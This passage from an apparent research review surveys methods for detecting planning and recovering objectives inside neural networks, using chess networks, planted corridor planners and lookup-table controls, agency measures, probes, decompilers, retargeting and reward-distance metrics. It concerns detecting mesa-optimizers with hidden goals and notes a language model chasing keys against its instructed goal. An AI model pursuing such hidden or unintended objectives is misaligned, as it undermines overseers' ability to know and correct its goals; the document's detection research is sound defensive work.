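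They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on them. Look-ahead still seemed to work. Overwriting the 3rd move's square had an unusually large effect, and a probe predicted the 3rd move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. The later layers increasingly favoured safe moves, whereas 87.3% of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice. When the researchers changed the activations in layer 13 to reduce the weight given to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 puzzles it had previously failed and to fail 129 it had previously solved.

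The policy network is trained to match the output of a tree search. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move, so the training criterion does not explain the network's mistakes. A network can therefore miss a short checkmate and still contain the look-ahead that finds it, which means that poor play is not enough to show that a network is a valid negative control.

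The forgotten puzzles also make the network's objective harder to record. In 97.0% of them, the network estimated a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move it chose. A detector that read this estimate might report the objective as "win the game", while one that inferred the objective from moves might report "win the game and keep the king safe".

### Separate computations for separate moves

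In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied BT4, a newer Leela network. They trained simpler layers to imitate its attention and MLP layers with only a few features active at a time. For a given move, they removed features one at a time, kept those that most affected the move's probability, and traced how the remaining features influenced each other.

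In one position White can give checkmate by capturing a pawn with the queen, but BT4 gave this move a probability of 28.8% and a quieter pawn capture 35.8%. Copying a feature for "defended by the enemy rook" onto the target square cut the probability of the checkmating move to 9.3%, so the network does take account of defenders. Removing a feature that detects one of White's own pawns, which has nothing to do with the checkmate, raised the move's probability to 90.6%. Lin and colleagues conclude that the network gave too much weight to defence in this position, much as Sandmann and colleagues found in the older one.

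Lin and colleagues also compared the 100 most influential features behind each of the network's top two moves. On average, the two sets shared roughly 13 features, an overlap of 7.05% (shared features divided by all features in either set). The average overlap was 1.63% when the network strongly preferred one move, and 0.17% for random sets. They describe this as parallel reasoning about different moves.

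The low overlap between the features used for different moves is weaker evidence of search than it may sound. BT4 computes each move's score from the squares where the move starts and ends, so two moves between different squares would use mostly different features even if the network scored each one by a heuristic. The overlap did rise to 13.7% when both moves started from the same square. To show that the network compares possible futures, an experiment would have to change the predicted consequences of one move and check the effect on the other, as Cruz's did.

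### Tests on unfamiliar boards

Another approach is to test the network on positions unlike those it was trained on. An explicit search program can use the rules to analyse unfamiliar positions, where stored patterns may no longer apply. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to copy Stockfish's best move on ChessBench positions, excluding those with features such as extra queens.

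On familiar boards, the network chose only legal moves. On puzzles of the kind that had been removed, 99.6% of its moves were legal and 67.7% matched Stockfish's first choice, compared with 70.5% matching on ordinary puzzles. On artificial boards crowded with knights and rooks, 90.2% of its moves were legal but only 2.0% matched Stockfish's first choice.

They also entered it in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, or of a related engine in Horde.

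| Game | What changes | Network's place out of six |
|---|---|---|
| Standard chess | Nothing | 3rd |
| Chess960 | Shuffled starting pieces | 5th |
| Horde | White has 36 pawns and no king | 6th |

The drop is consistent with a player that relies more on familiar patterns than on search. But a network that searched internally could show the same drop, because it would still have to judge the positions it reached, and those judgments could fail on strange boards. Against Lichess players, the network did about as well at Chess960 (a rating of 1571) as at standard chess (1550), perhaps because humans also rely on familiar openings. Both ratings are close to the average Lichess player's, so this network would be of little use as a strong control even if we were certain it didn't search.

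### Choosing the controls

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses the term "dead salmon" only for cases where a method finds an explanation in a system known to lack the relevant mechanism. No strong trained chess network currently meets that condition. To get a control that does, an experimenter has to use a network that either lacks general chess skill or was not trained in the ordinary way.

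A lookup table, like the one for the corridor, gives up both. Chess has far too many positions for a complete table, but a test uses only a limited number. The experimenter could write the best move for each of 10,000 hard puzzles into a network's weights, with one hidden unit responding to each position. The network would then solve every puzzle without searching. If the detector needs altered boards, as Jenner and colleagues' method does, the table must include those too. As with a compiled network, the weights could reveal how the network was made.

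A shallow policy network looks like a more natural control than the table. The experimenter can train a network of one or two layers on the same data as the target and have it choose moves in a single pass. It has too few layers to follow a long line step by step and carry the result back, though it could still compare a few immediate options side by side. It will also be weaker than the target, so a fair test should use only positions where both find the best move. Jenner and colleagues deliberately excluded these easy positions because the target may not need to look ahead in them. The table covers the hard positions, so the two controls work best together.

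| Control | What the experimenter knows | Meaning of a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | It does not search | False alarm, perhaps caused by good moves |
| Shallow network | It cannot follow long lines | False alarm if the detector reports a long plan; unclear if it reports a one-step comparison |
| Random copy of the target | It has learned nothing | False alarm produced by the method itself |
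| Strong searchless network | Its status is unknown | A hypothesis to test by intervention |
| Leela's policy network | It looks ahead in some positions | Probably correct for look-ahead; unscored for search |

The experimenter should leave the strong searchless network out of the false positive rate. Including it would count a detector as wrong for finding real look-ahead and as right for missing it. If a detector reports a future move, the experimenter can test that report by overwriting the network's activations at the move's square, just as interventions can test unrecorded claims about the Sokoban network.

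MAIA-3, a network trained to imitate human players, allows a further check. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that it predicts the move a human played 57.1% of the time, without search. Its input includes both players' ratings, so an experimenter can change how strongly it plays while keeping the weights and the board the same. If a detector reports a planner at a rating of 2500 but not at 1000, the detector may be responding to skill, or the network may look further ahead when it imitates stronger players, who presumably do so themselves. Repeating the interventions on future squares at both ratings would help to distinguish these explanations. If those squares matter equally at both ratings, the detector is probably measuring skill.

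## Running detectors on the planted networks

The corridor set contains a planner that seeks green by comparing routes, a similar planner that seeks the exit, a third that seeks green by working backwards, and a lookup table that copies the green planners' moves. Whether a detector can tell them apart depends largely on its input. Some methods need only a record of moves, some also need to change the environment, and others need the network's activations or weights. Hardly anyone has run these methods on a network with a known planner, so we mostly have to infer their results on the corridor from their definitions.

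### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of predicting a system's moves, much as Langosco and colleagues' formal test does. A "device" description maps what the system perceives to what it does. An "agent" description names a goal and predicts the moves that best serve it, apart from occasional errors. Let $M_d$ and $M_g$ be the average probabilities that the two kinds of description give to the observed moves. If both kinds are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

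$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{moves}) = \frac{M_g}{M_d + M_g}.$$

One test of this method used a grid world with four coloured balloons. A path straight to one balloon favoured the agent descriptions by about 940 to 1, while running in circles strongly favoured the device descriptions. A path that headed for one balloon and then turned towards another also favoured the device descriptions, unless the agent descriptions allowed for a change of goal. The experimenter could set the paths by hand, so the behaviour was known, but the test involved no neural networks.

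Suppose an observer records the target's move once for each of the corridor's twelve inputs. A description with green as the goal and an unknown error rate gives those moves a probability of 1/13. A device description with a separate unknown response for every input gives them a probability of $(1/2)^{12}$, or 1/4096. With green and the exit as the two candidate goals, the probability that the target is an agent is 99.4%. The lookup table makes the same twelve moves, so it gets 99.4% too. The figure depends on the choice of device descriptions. If the devices described respond only to which side green is on, the device explanation becomes much simpler and the probability of an agent falls to 65%.

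The result also depends on which layouts the observer uses. If the observer records only the three moves in the test layout, green and the exit are equally likely goals, because an exit-seeker that errs every time makes the same moves as a perfect green-seeker.

Classing the lookup table as an agent is correct by this definition, which Orseau and colleagues intend to be relative to the observer. They point out that the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo is purely reactive without its tree search, yet by far the simplest way to describe it is as wanting to win. The lookup table result is a false alarm only if someone takes it as evidence that the table performs a search.

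### Changing the effects of actions

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that this comparison considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to fit a pipe perfectly is optimal for blocking the water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

In one example, a mouse stands on ice in the middle of three squares, with cheese on the right 90% of the time. If an experimenter lowers that to 10% and the mouse can learn of the change, it starts going left. The algorithm runs this kind of test on every pair of variables, changing how one behaves while holding everything else fixed and checking whether the rule behind the other changes in response. It then cuts off the first variable's effects and tries again. If the mouse's policy still responds,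 the mouse values that variable for its own sake. When the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so its position was only a means to the cheese.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithm correctly finds every decision and objective under five assumptions. Two of these are that agents always play optimally and that the experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any way.

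To apply this to the corridor, an experimenter could reverse the controls so that "left" moves the agent right. The green planner's world model is in its weights, so it would still output "left" and walk to the exit, as would the lookup table. Neither would count as an agent, so the method would miss a genuine planner. Kenton and colleagues expect this result. By their definition, a trained policy usually isn't an agent, because its weights no longer change, but the policy together with its training process is one. Retraining would correct both the planner and the table, so it wouldn't distinguish them either.

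The experimenter could instead put the movement rule in the input, so that the network reads which way each action leads. A planner that used this information would adapt to reversed controls, while the twelve-entry table would not. A table with 24 entries would match the planner again, so the change helps only when there are too many possible rules to store in a table.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

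MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, raise another problem with this approach. Whether a system counts as an agent depends on which variables the researcher labels as "mechanisms", and the same situation can be labelled either way. The planners and the table all respond to green's position in the corridor, so they all count as agents if that position is labelled a mechanism, and none do if it is labelled an ordinary observation.

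They propose a number instead of a yes-or-no answer, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better someone can predict a policy $\pi$ by assuming that it pursues a goal $U$ than by guessing at random:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\sum_t \Big(\log \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \tfrac{1}{|A|}\Big)\right].$$

Here $|A|$ is the number of available actions, and $\pi_\beta$ is a model of an imperfect agent that pursues $U$. It chooses each action with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta\, Q_\beta(s,a))$, where $Q_\beta$ is the action's value if the agent goes on choosing in this way. At $\beta = 0$ the model acts randomly, at large positive values it acts optimally, and at large negative values it does as badly as possible. When the environment's rules are known, the algorithm is short:

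1. Start with a guess for $\beta$ and compute $\pi_\beta$ with a soft form of value iteration.
2. Compare how much of $U$ the observed policy and $\pi_\beta$ each earn on average.
3. Raise $\beta$ if the observed policy earns more, and lower it if it earns less.
4. Repeat until the two match, then calculate the score.

For a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best model predicts its choices with an average log-probability of −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, or log 2, which is the most a two-way choice can contribute. Each choice this second mouse makes doubles the odds that it is pursuing the goal rather than acting randomly.

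In the corridor, both green planners and the lookup table score 0.69 per choice for green. When green and the exit are in the same cell, all three also score 0.69 for the exit.

Keeping the two tiles apart doesn't fully solve this. In a corridor of three cells with green at one end and the exit at the other, a green-seeker scores 0.69 for the exit as well as for green, because MEG gives perfect avoidance the same score as perfect pursuit. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative for policies that do worse than random. An experimenter could also mix all four layouts equally. The green-seeker then reaches the exit exactly half the time, as a random policy would, and scores 0.69 for green and 0 for the exit. In the five-cell corridor, the exit score would be close to 0.

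If the goal is unknown, a second version of the algorithm adjusts the utility function along with $\beta$, for instance by training a small neural network to represent it. This makes false alarms more likely. For example, a network with random weights might always go left and so get the maximum score for the goal "reach cell 1". Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the goal of taking exactly the actions it takes. The experimenter should therefore decide in advance which quantities the utility function may depend on, such as the colour of the tile the agent reaches.

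MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG on policies with known rewards in CliffWorld, a small grid where wind sometimes blows the agent towards a cliff. As they widened the goal from one square to four, the optimal policy's score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9. The score for a fitted utility function stayed between 32 and 35, because the policy always headed for the nearest part of the goal. A detector would therefore get a higher score by reporting a narrower goal than the one in the record.

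Mistakes also had a large effect. A policy that acted randomly 10% of the time scored only 2.4 for the true reward but 26.1 for a fitted one. This is probably because $\pi_\beta$ makes serious mistakes rarely and minor ones often, whereas random actions don't depend on how serious a mistake would be. A planted network that makes occasional mistakes could therefore get a low score for its true objective.

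In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025) distinguish a weak agent from one that isn't trying. They first estimate an agent's capabilities, then score its performance from 0 for random behaviour to 1 for full use of those capabilities. A green planner that looks only two steps ahead and guesses in cell 4 could still score 1 on this measure, although the guess would lower its MEG score. The lookup table would also score 1.

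| Method | Input | Green planners | Exit planner | Lookup table | Failure the set reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents and devices | Moves | Agent, seeks green | Agent, seeks exit | Agent, seeks green | Finds a planner in stored moves |
| Discovering agents | Responses to changed effects | Not an agent | Not an agent | Not an agent | Misses planners with fixed weights |
| MEG, all four layouts | Moves and access to the environment | 0.69 per choice for green | 0.69 per choice for exit | 0.69 per choice for green | Finds a planner in stored moves |
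| Capability-relative score for green | Performance and tests of capability | 1 | Below 0 in the test layout | 1 | Finds a planner in stored moves |

### Whether goals can be measured at all

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no measure of goal-directedness is objective. They think a high score shows only that a particular model of agents fits the system well.

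Part of Rajcic and Søgaard's case is that the same behaviour can fit more than one goal. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin, and many matches fit both. In the corridor, "reach green" and "reach green within three moves" predict the same action on all twelve inputs, because green is never more than three steps away. Rajcic and Søgaard also consider cases where actions make no difference, such as a grid with no cheese, so random behaviour is as good as any other. MEG gives a score of 0 in such cases, but they reply that whether an action "makes a difference" depends on how the researcher sets up the model. They also argue that the calculation becomes intractable with several agents that each have to reason about the others.

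The researchers don't think looking inside a network solves the problem. Very different mechanisms can implement the same goal, and part of a goal may lie in the environment. For example, a mouse that searches for cheese might represent only "something yellow". As a test, they trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two simple classification tasks, then trained other classifiers to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance.

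Someone who uses these measures can accept much of this criticism. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to treating them as practical tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings. A planted network is a suitable setting because the experimenter decides before the test whether "within three moves" counts as a correct answer, so the marking rules settle how to handle a vague goal. This reply doesn't extend to an ordinary network, because nobody has written down its intended goal.

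Their argument also seems stronger against attributing goals than against finding mechanisms. A network's activations can definitively show whether it computes a score for each route, even if the name of the goal remains debatable. The failed classifiers are weak evidence here, because the networks being examined were themselves simple classifiers that didn't need to pursue anything, and Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the failure may be due to the kind of classifier they used. Still, the failure suggests that a few hundred examples of raw weights aren't enough to recognise a goal.

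### Probes and decoded maps

Methods that look inside the network should be able to separate the planners from the table, though not all of them do.

| Method and input | Target | Exit planner | Backwards planner | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe (activations) | Finds scores | Finds scores | Finds scores | Finds scores that don't exist |
| Map decoder (activations) | Correct map | Correct map | Correct map | Correct map |
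| Decompiler (weights) | Scores eight routes by green | Scores eight routes by the exit | Spreads value from green | Looks up a move |
| Comparison with a twin that has the opposite goal (both networks' weights) | Reward differs | Reward differs | Reward differs | Six stored moves differ |
| Retargeting (edits to the network) | One edit redirects it | One edit redirects it | One edit redirects it | Needs six edits |

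Probes do badly because the corridor is so simple. Every score in the backwards planner depends only on which end is green, so a probe that can read green's position can output all the scores, and the future moves too, even if the network never computes them. A detector based on probes would therefore report a planner in the table. Larger mazes with random walls are a better test because a simple probe can't easily work out the scores from the input. The experimenter should still run the same probe on the raw input, as Bush and colleagues did for Sokoban, and on a lookup table that covers the test mazes.

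*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) shows how much a probe can recover from an ordinary language model, GPT-OSS-20B. The model read a maze as text, reasoned in writing, and chose one move at a time. The researchers trained probes to predict what a square contained from its coordinates and the model's activations just before the reasoning began. A small two-layer probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. On 11 by 11 mazes it reached 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The decoded positions of the agent and the goal were less than two squares off on average, but the walls were much less clear.

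The researchers then checked the model's moves against the decoded maps, and 82.5% were optimal. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map. The model may therefore have been pursuing its goal competently with an inaccurate picture of the maze. However, slightly more of its moves, about 87%, were optimal in the real maze. More moves fitted the decoded map when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but allowing more positions makes almost any move easier to fit.

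A planted network could test this interpretation. The planner described earlier, for example, seeks green, but its world model always places green at the exit. In the test layout, the world model therefore puts green in cell 5, while the input shows it in cell 1. The GPT-OSS-20B probes were trained on the true contents of the maze. A probe trained that way might well read the copy of the input in the residual stream and report cell 1, which is green's true location but not the one in the world model that the planner uses.

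The researchers also tried to decode the model's next ten moves. The decoder had to output all ten at once so that it couldn't base later guesses on earlier ones. It predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time after the reasoning, compared with 41.5% before. Longer plans were easier to decode before the reasoning, but even then the decoder got all of the first five moves right only 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would succeed about 0.1% of the time, but that is a weak baseline because a decoder that knew only the rough direction of the goal would also beat it. As a better control, the researchers varied the decoder's size. A four-layer decoder did not consistently beat a two-layer one, which suggests that the decoder wasn't solving the maze by itself.

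Interventions gave much less support. The researchers replaced activations with those from a maze where the agent or the goal had moved. This changed the model's choices only when they did it in every layer at once, and only at the tokens that described the maze or those just before the answer. Changing a single layer at the positions where the probes had decoded the map had no effect. The information may be spread across many places, or the model may not use the copy that the probes found.

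When a maze contained a key with no door to open, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. A detector that reported "collect keys" would have identified a real tendency of the model, but not the goal in its instructions.

### From weights back to a program

A decompiler would be the most direct detector, because it turns weights into a program that the experimenter can compare with the planted one. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) built and tested one in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*. They generated about 533,000 random RASP programs, compiled them with Tracr, and trained a transformer to recover each program from the compiled network's weights.

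On 1,000 new programs, the decompiler's output matched the original exactly in 26% of cases and computed the same function in 73%. The exact-match rate matters more for detecting planners. A table from inputs to moves computes the same function as the corridor planner, so it would count as a success by the looser standard even though it leaves out the search. Different small programs can easily compute the same function. In a sample of 10,000, about 60% gave the same outputs as some other program on 1,000 test inputs, but only about 5% were exact duplicates.

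This decompiler would probably fail on the corridor planner anyway. Thurnherr and Riesen excluded programs that combine two sequences more than twice, because Tracr took several minutes to compile some of them. The corridor planner combines two sequences four times, once in each sweep and once when it picks a side. An experimenter would have to train a new decompiler on programs that include planners, then test it on planners that were not in the training set. Sun and Toneva mention a set of 121 RASP programs written by GPT-4, which could be used to further test the decompiler on ordinary programs.

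Thurnherr and Riesen also warn that their decompiler is far from practical use on trained networks, partly because it has about a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it decompiles.

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) uses trained transformers instead. Its method rewrites the whole network as a program, which it can do exactly if the normalisation steps behave like linear ones. The resulting program is enormous because it has a separate variable for every path through the layers. The method then deletes the parts that hardly affect the output and replaces others with simple named operations. The shortened program counts as faithful if it makes the same predictions as the network on at least 90% of inputs.

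Decompiling small transformers that could handle longer inputs than those in training often recovered short programs that matched what theory predicted, such as counting tokens to find the most common one. It failed on transformers that couldn't handle longer inputs. A network with a messy planner might fail in the same way, so a failure to decompile isn't evidence of a lookup table. Success could be more informative, because the short program for a lookup table should contain a single unexplained function from input to move.

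A program with the wrong goal could meet the 90% standard. If green and the exit were apart in only 5% of the test inputs, a program that seeks the exit would match a green-seeking network on the other 95% and pass. The experimenter should report the match separately for the layouts where green and the exit are apart. The input would also need some changes, because the method works on GPT-2-style models, in which each token can only use information from earlier ones. In the corridor, each cell uses information from its neighbours on both sides.

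### Comparing networks trained on different rewards

If two networks differ only in their goals, comparing them should show where the goals are. The compiled green planner and its exit-seeking twin differ only in two reward entries. Two lookup tables with the same pair of goals differ in six stored moves across the two layouts where the tiles are apart.

The comparison is much less clean with trained networks. A researcher can train an agent on one reward, copy it, train the copy further on another reward, and subtract the weights. But the extra training may also change the agent's stored habits and improve its world model. In one small experiment of this kind, reversing the weight change did not produce the opposite preference. Averaging over many different changes of reward might cancel some of the unrelated effects.

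Another approach is to alternate quickly between two rewards. A small agent trained to collect blue keys and purple keys in turn soon needed only a few rounds of training to switch between them, fewer than it had needed to learn either task at first. It must have kept something useful for both tasks, which could be a shared planner with a replaceable goal or general skill at moving around the grid.

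An experimenter could make two copies of a planted network, retrain only the reward entries in one and all the weights in the other, then test whether a comparison method finds the reward entries in both.

In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) trained 100 tables of action values, half with rewards from a distribution that favours sparse rewards and half with rewards from a more general one. They then trained classifiers to predict which group a policy came from. The rewards in this test were known, but the classifiers were given only policies, so a green planner and the table that copies it would get the same label.

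### Retargeting

*How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* proposes that researchers find a network's internal search and its representation of a desired goal, then connect the search to that goal. The essay calls this retargeting the search. The proposal assumes that the network contains a search that can serve different goals, and that the network represents the desired goal in a form researchers can find.

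Several commenters doubt that trained networks will have such a search. One points out that a chess engine gets much of its strength from heuristics and endgame tables that are useful only for winning. Most of that knowledge would be useless if the engine's goal were to have as many pawns as possible. The essay's defenders reply that many shortcuts depend on the environment, not the goal. For example, straight-line distance helps guide a search to any point in a maze. Both sides could be right about different networks, and as with MuZero's policy prior, a goal-specific shortcut can make a network that really does plan seem impossible to redirect.

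When retargeting is used as a detector in the corridor, an edit that changes the goal from green to the exit should change the network's moves on the six inputs where the two tiles are apart and leave them the same on the six where they coincide. The second condition matters because an edit that simply swaps "left" and "right" at the output also flips every move in the test layout, and it works on the lookup table as well as on the planner. But that edit also makes the agent walk away from both tiles when they are in the same cell, so the layouts that couldn't separate the goals earlier expose the false result here.

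Even a perfect score on all twelve inputs doesn't prove that the network is searching. A single edit can change the simple rule "move towards green" to "move towards the exit", even though the rule never compares possible futures. The experimenter should therefore test the planner separately after retargeting. For the backwards planner, the earlier test of changing a single cell's score would work, because the simple rule has no such score to change.

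Researchers have run parts of this test. *InterpBench* swaps recorded variables in networks with known circuits, but only to build and check those networks. Mini and colleagues redirected a maze agent by editing its activations, but nobody had planted its goal. There seems to be no published experiment in which researchers hide the location of a planted goal, use a detector to try to find and replace the goal, and then check whether the same planner pursues the new one.

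## Scoring a detection and a recovered objective

Suppose an experimenter runs a detector on 20 planted planners and 20 controls. For each network, the detector outputs whether the network contains an optimizer and, if so, what the objective is. The two answers should be scored separately. Detection should be scored first, because an objective recovered from a lookup table doesn't describe anything inside the table.

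### False alarms and base rates

Suppose the detector flags 18 of the 20 planners and 4 of the 20 controls. Its hit rate is 90%, its false alarm rate is 20%, and 18 of its 22 alarms (82%) are correct. The 82% depends on the experimenter's choice to put planners in half of the tested networks. If one ordinary network in 100 contains an optimizer, a batch of 1,000 has 10 optimizers and 990 other networks. At the same rates, the detector would flag 9 of the optimizers and 198 of the others, so only about 4% of its alarms would be correct.

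For a hit rate $h$, a false alarm rate $f$ and a base rate $b$ (the share of networks that contain an optimizer), the calculation is

$$P(\text{optimizer} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{h\,b}{h\,b + f\,(1-b)}.$$

Nobody knows the base rate $b$ for ordinary networks, and it may not have a sharp value if optimization comes in degrees, so it is best to report the result for several values of $b$. If one network in ten were an optimizer, a third of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

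At a base rate of one in 100, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.9% for half of the alarms to be correct. Twenty controls are too few to show that, because even with no false alarms among them, the true rate could be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). The experimenter would need about 330 controls with no false alarms. Making that many is feasible, but 330 variants of one lookup table would mostly test a single design, so the designs should vary too.

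An average false-alarm rate can also hide where the errors come from. If five of the 20 controls are lookup tables and all four false alarms come from them, the detector fails on 80% of the tables and none of the other controls. The experimenter should report a separate rate for each kind of control, because a set of ordinary networks is unlikely to contain the same mixture.

If a second detector had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, requiring both to agree would raise the share of correct alarms to only 17%. The actual share would probably be lower, because a table that sets off a false alarm in one probe is likely to set one off in another.

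### Why an exact match is the wrong test

A detector can recover the right objective and return the wrong numbers, for example by doubling the planted reward. Potential shaping is a less obvious case. It assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and changes the reward for a move from $s$ to $s'$ to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The agent receives a state's potential, discounted, when it arrives and pays it back when it leaves.

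In the corridor's test layout, with green in cell 1, suppose cell 4 has a potential of 2 and every other cell has 0. The step from cell 3 to cell 4 now earns 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, which is more than green earns. But leaving cell 4 in either direction gives a reward of −2. An agent in cell 3 that steps right and then turns back for green gets 1.8 − 1.8 + 0.729 = 0.729, while an agent that goes straight to green gets 0.9. Both totals are the same as before the shaping, so left is still the best move.

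The end cells must keep a potential of 0. If cell 5 had a potential of 2, the episode would end before that potential was subtracted, and an agent in cell 3 could get 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62 by going right. A detector that returned this reward would have recovered the wrong objective.

When moves are uncertain, rewards can also shift between an action's possible outcomes without changing its average reward, which is called S′-redistribution. Suppose a step left succeeds 80% of the time and fails 20% of the time. Rewards of 1 for success and 0 for failure average 0.8, but so do rewards of 0 for success and 4 for failure. In the corridor, where moves always succeed, S′-redistribution only means that impossible moves, such as a jump from cell 2 to cell 5, can have any reward.

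*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) uses an earlier theorem showing that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order if and only if some combination of positive scaling, potential shaping and S′-redistribution turns one into the other.

### Two distances between rewards

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced the EPIC distance (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which treats rewards as equivalent if they differ only by positive scaling and shaping. Its first step removes the shaping:

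$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $S$, $S'$ and $A$ are states and an action drawn independently at random. The second step computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two resulting rewards over a chosen set of moves, called the coverage distribution, and converts it to $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Over the corridor's six possible moves, the planted reward and its shaped copy have a correlation of only 0.38 before the first step. Afterwards they are identical, so their EPIC distance is 0.

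EPIC does not use the environment's movement rules, which is convenient if the rules may change. However, its first step needs rewards for moves that cannot happen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that a learned reward may be inaccurate for these moves because its training data did not include them.

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that do use the movement rules. A STARC distance also ignores S′-redistribution. One version has these steps:

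1. Replace each reward by $\mathbb{E}_{S'}[R(s,a,S') + \gamma V^\pi(S') - V^\pi(s)]$, where $V^\pi$ is the value of some fixed policy, such as moving at random, under that reward. This removes shaping and redistribution.
2. Divide the result by its overall size, which removes scaling.
3. Measure the distance between the two results.

The table shows the first step for the test layout, using random moves as the fixed policy.

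| Move | Green reward | Shaped copy | Both after step 1 | Exit reward after step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 → 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.330 | −0.170 |
| 2 → 3 | 0 | 0 | −0.330 | 0.170 |
| 3 → 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.225 | −0.225 |
| 3 → 4 | 0 | 1.8 | −0.225 | 0.225 |
| 4 → 3 | 0 | −2 | 0.170 | −0.330 |
| 4 → 5 | 0 | −2 | −0.170 | 0.330 |

With straight-line lengths in steps 2 and 3, the STARC distance between the green and exit rewards is 1.93 out of 2. Their EPIC distance is 0.77 out of 1 if each reward depends only on the cell entered and the six moves count equally. The two goals are closer to opposites under STARC because every step towards one end of this corridor is a step away from the other.

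Both distances are pseudometrics. Unlike a true metric, a pseudometric can be 0 for two reward functions with different values (*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, 2025).

### What the distances guarantee

Gleave and colleagues prove that EPIC limits the harm from using the wrong reward. If $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ are optimal for $R_A$ and $R_B$, and $G_A$ is the expected return under $R_A$, then

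$$G_A(\pi_A) - G_A(\pi_B) \le \frac{16K\,\|R_A\|_2}{1-\gamma}\, D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B).$$

$K$ grows if the coverage distribution gives too little weight to moves that the two policies make. The bound holds even under new movement rules, but it is loose. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it multiplies the distance by at least 160 times the size of the reward.

STARC distances have stronger guarantees than EPIC within a fixed environment. Skalse and colleagues prove that the STARC distance is 0 exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way. They also prove that the worst loss from trusting the wrong reward, as a share of the range of possible returns, lies between two constant multiples of the distance. EPIC has neither the upper nor the lower bound on this measure of loss, and it can give a positive distance to two rewards that rank all policies the same way in every environment.

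Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance can give a lower bound in every environment, since actions might have no effect. STARC avoids this problem by fixing the movement rules, so the experimenter has to recompute the distance when those rules change.

Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the STARC version described above had a correlation of 0.856 with regret (the loss from optimizing the wrong reward), compared with 0.778 for EPIC. In larger environments, researchers have to estimate the distance by sampling, which can inflate it. For a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between a reward and its own shaped copy, although the true distance is 0. Between the reward and its negative, the estimate was 1.71. The estimates ranked the rewards sensibly, but 0.90 would look like a serious error to someone who didn't know the scale.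 An experimenter should therefore also report the estimates for a shaped copy and for the negative of the planted reward.

The distance between two rewards also depends on the situations used to compute it. In the corridor's training layouts, green and the exit share a cell, so both rewards are identical and their distance is 0. Gleave and colleagues built a similar example called Mirage, a reward that matches the true one except near one spot, where it is higher than at the real goal. The EPIC distance between Mirage and the true reward was 0.017 on moves from random exploration, which rarely reached that spot, and 0.397 on a mixture of random and expert moves. Agents trained on Mirage had an average return of −30.4, compared with −5.19 for agents trained on the true reward.

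None of this measures detection, because a lookup table that copies a planner can fit the same reward as the planner. This is a problem for *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (Kapelko, 2026), which proposes, without experiments, to detect mesa-optimizers by their STARC distance from an ideal "agentic" reward.

### What the evidence can identify

A detector may return the wrong reward because its input does not determine the right one. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows how much of a reward remains unknown even with unlimited data.

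| Evidence | What remains unknown |
|---|---|
| All optimal actions in every state | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal |
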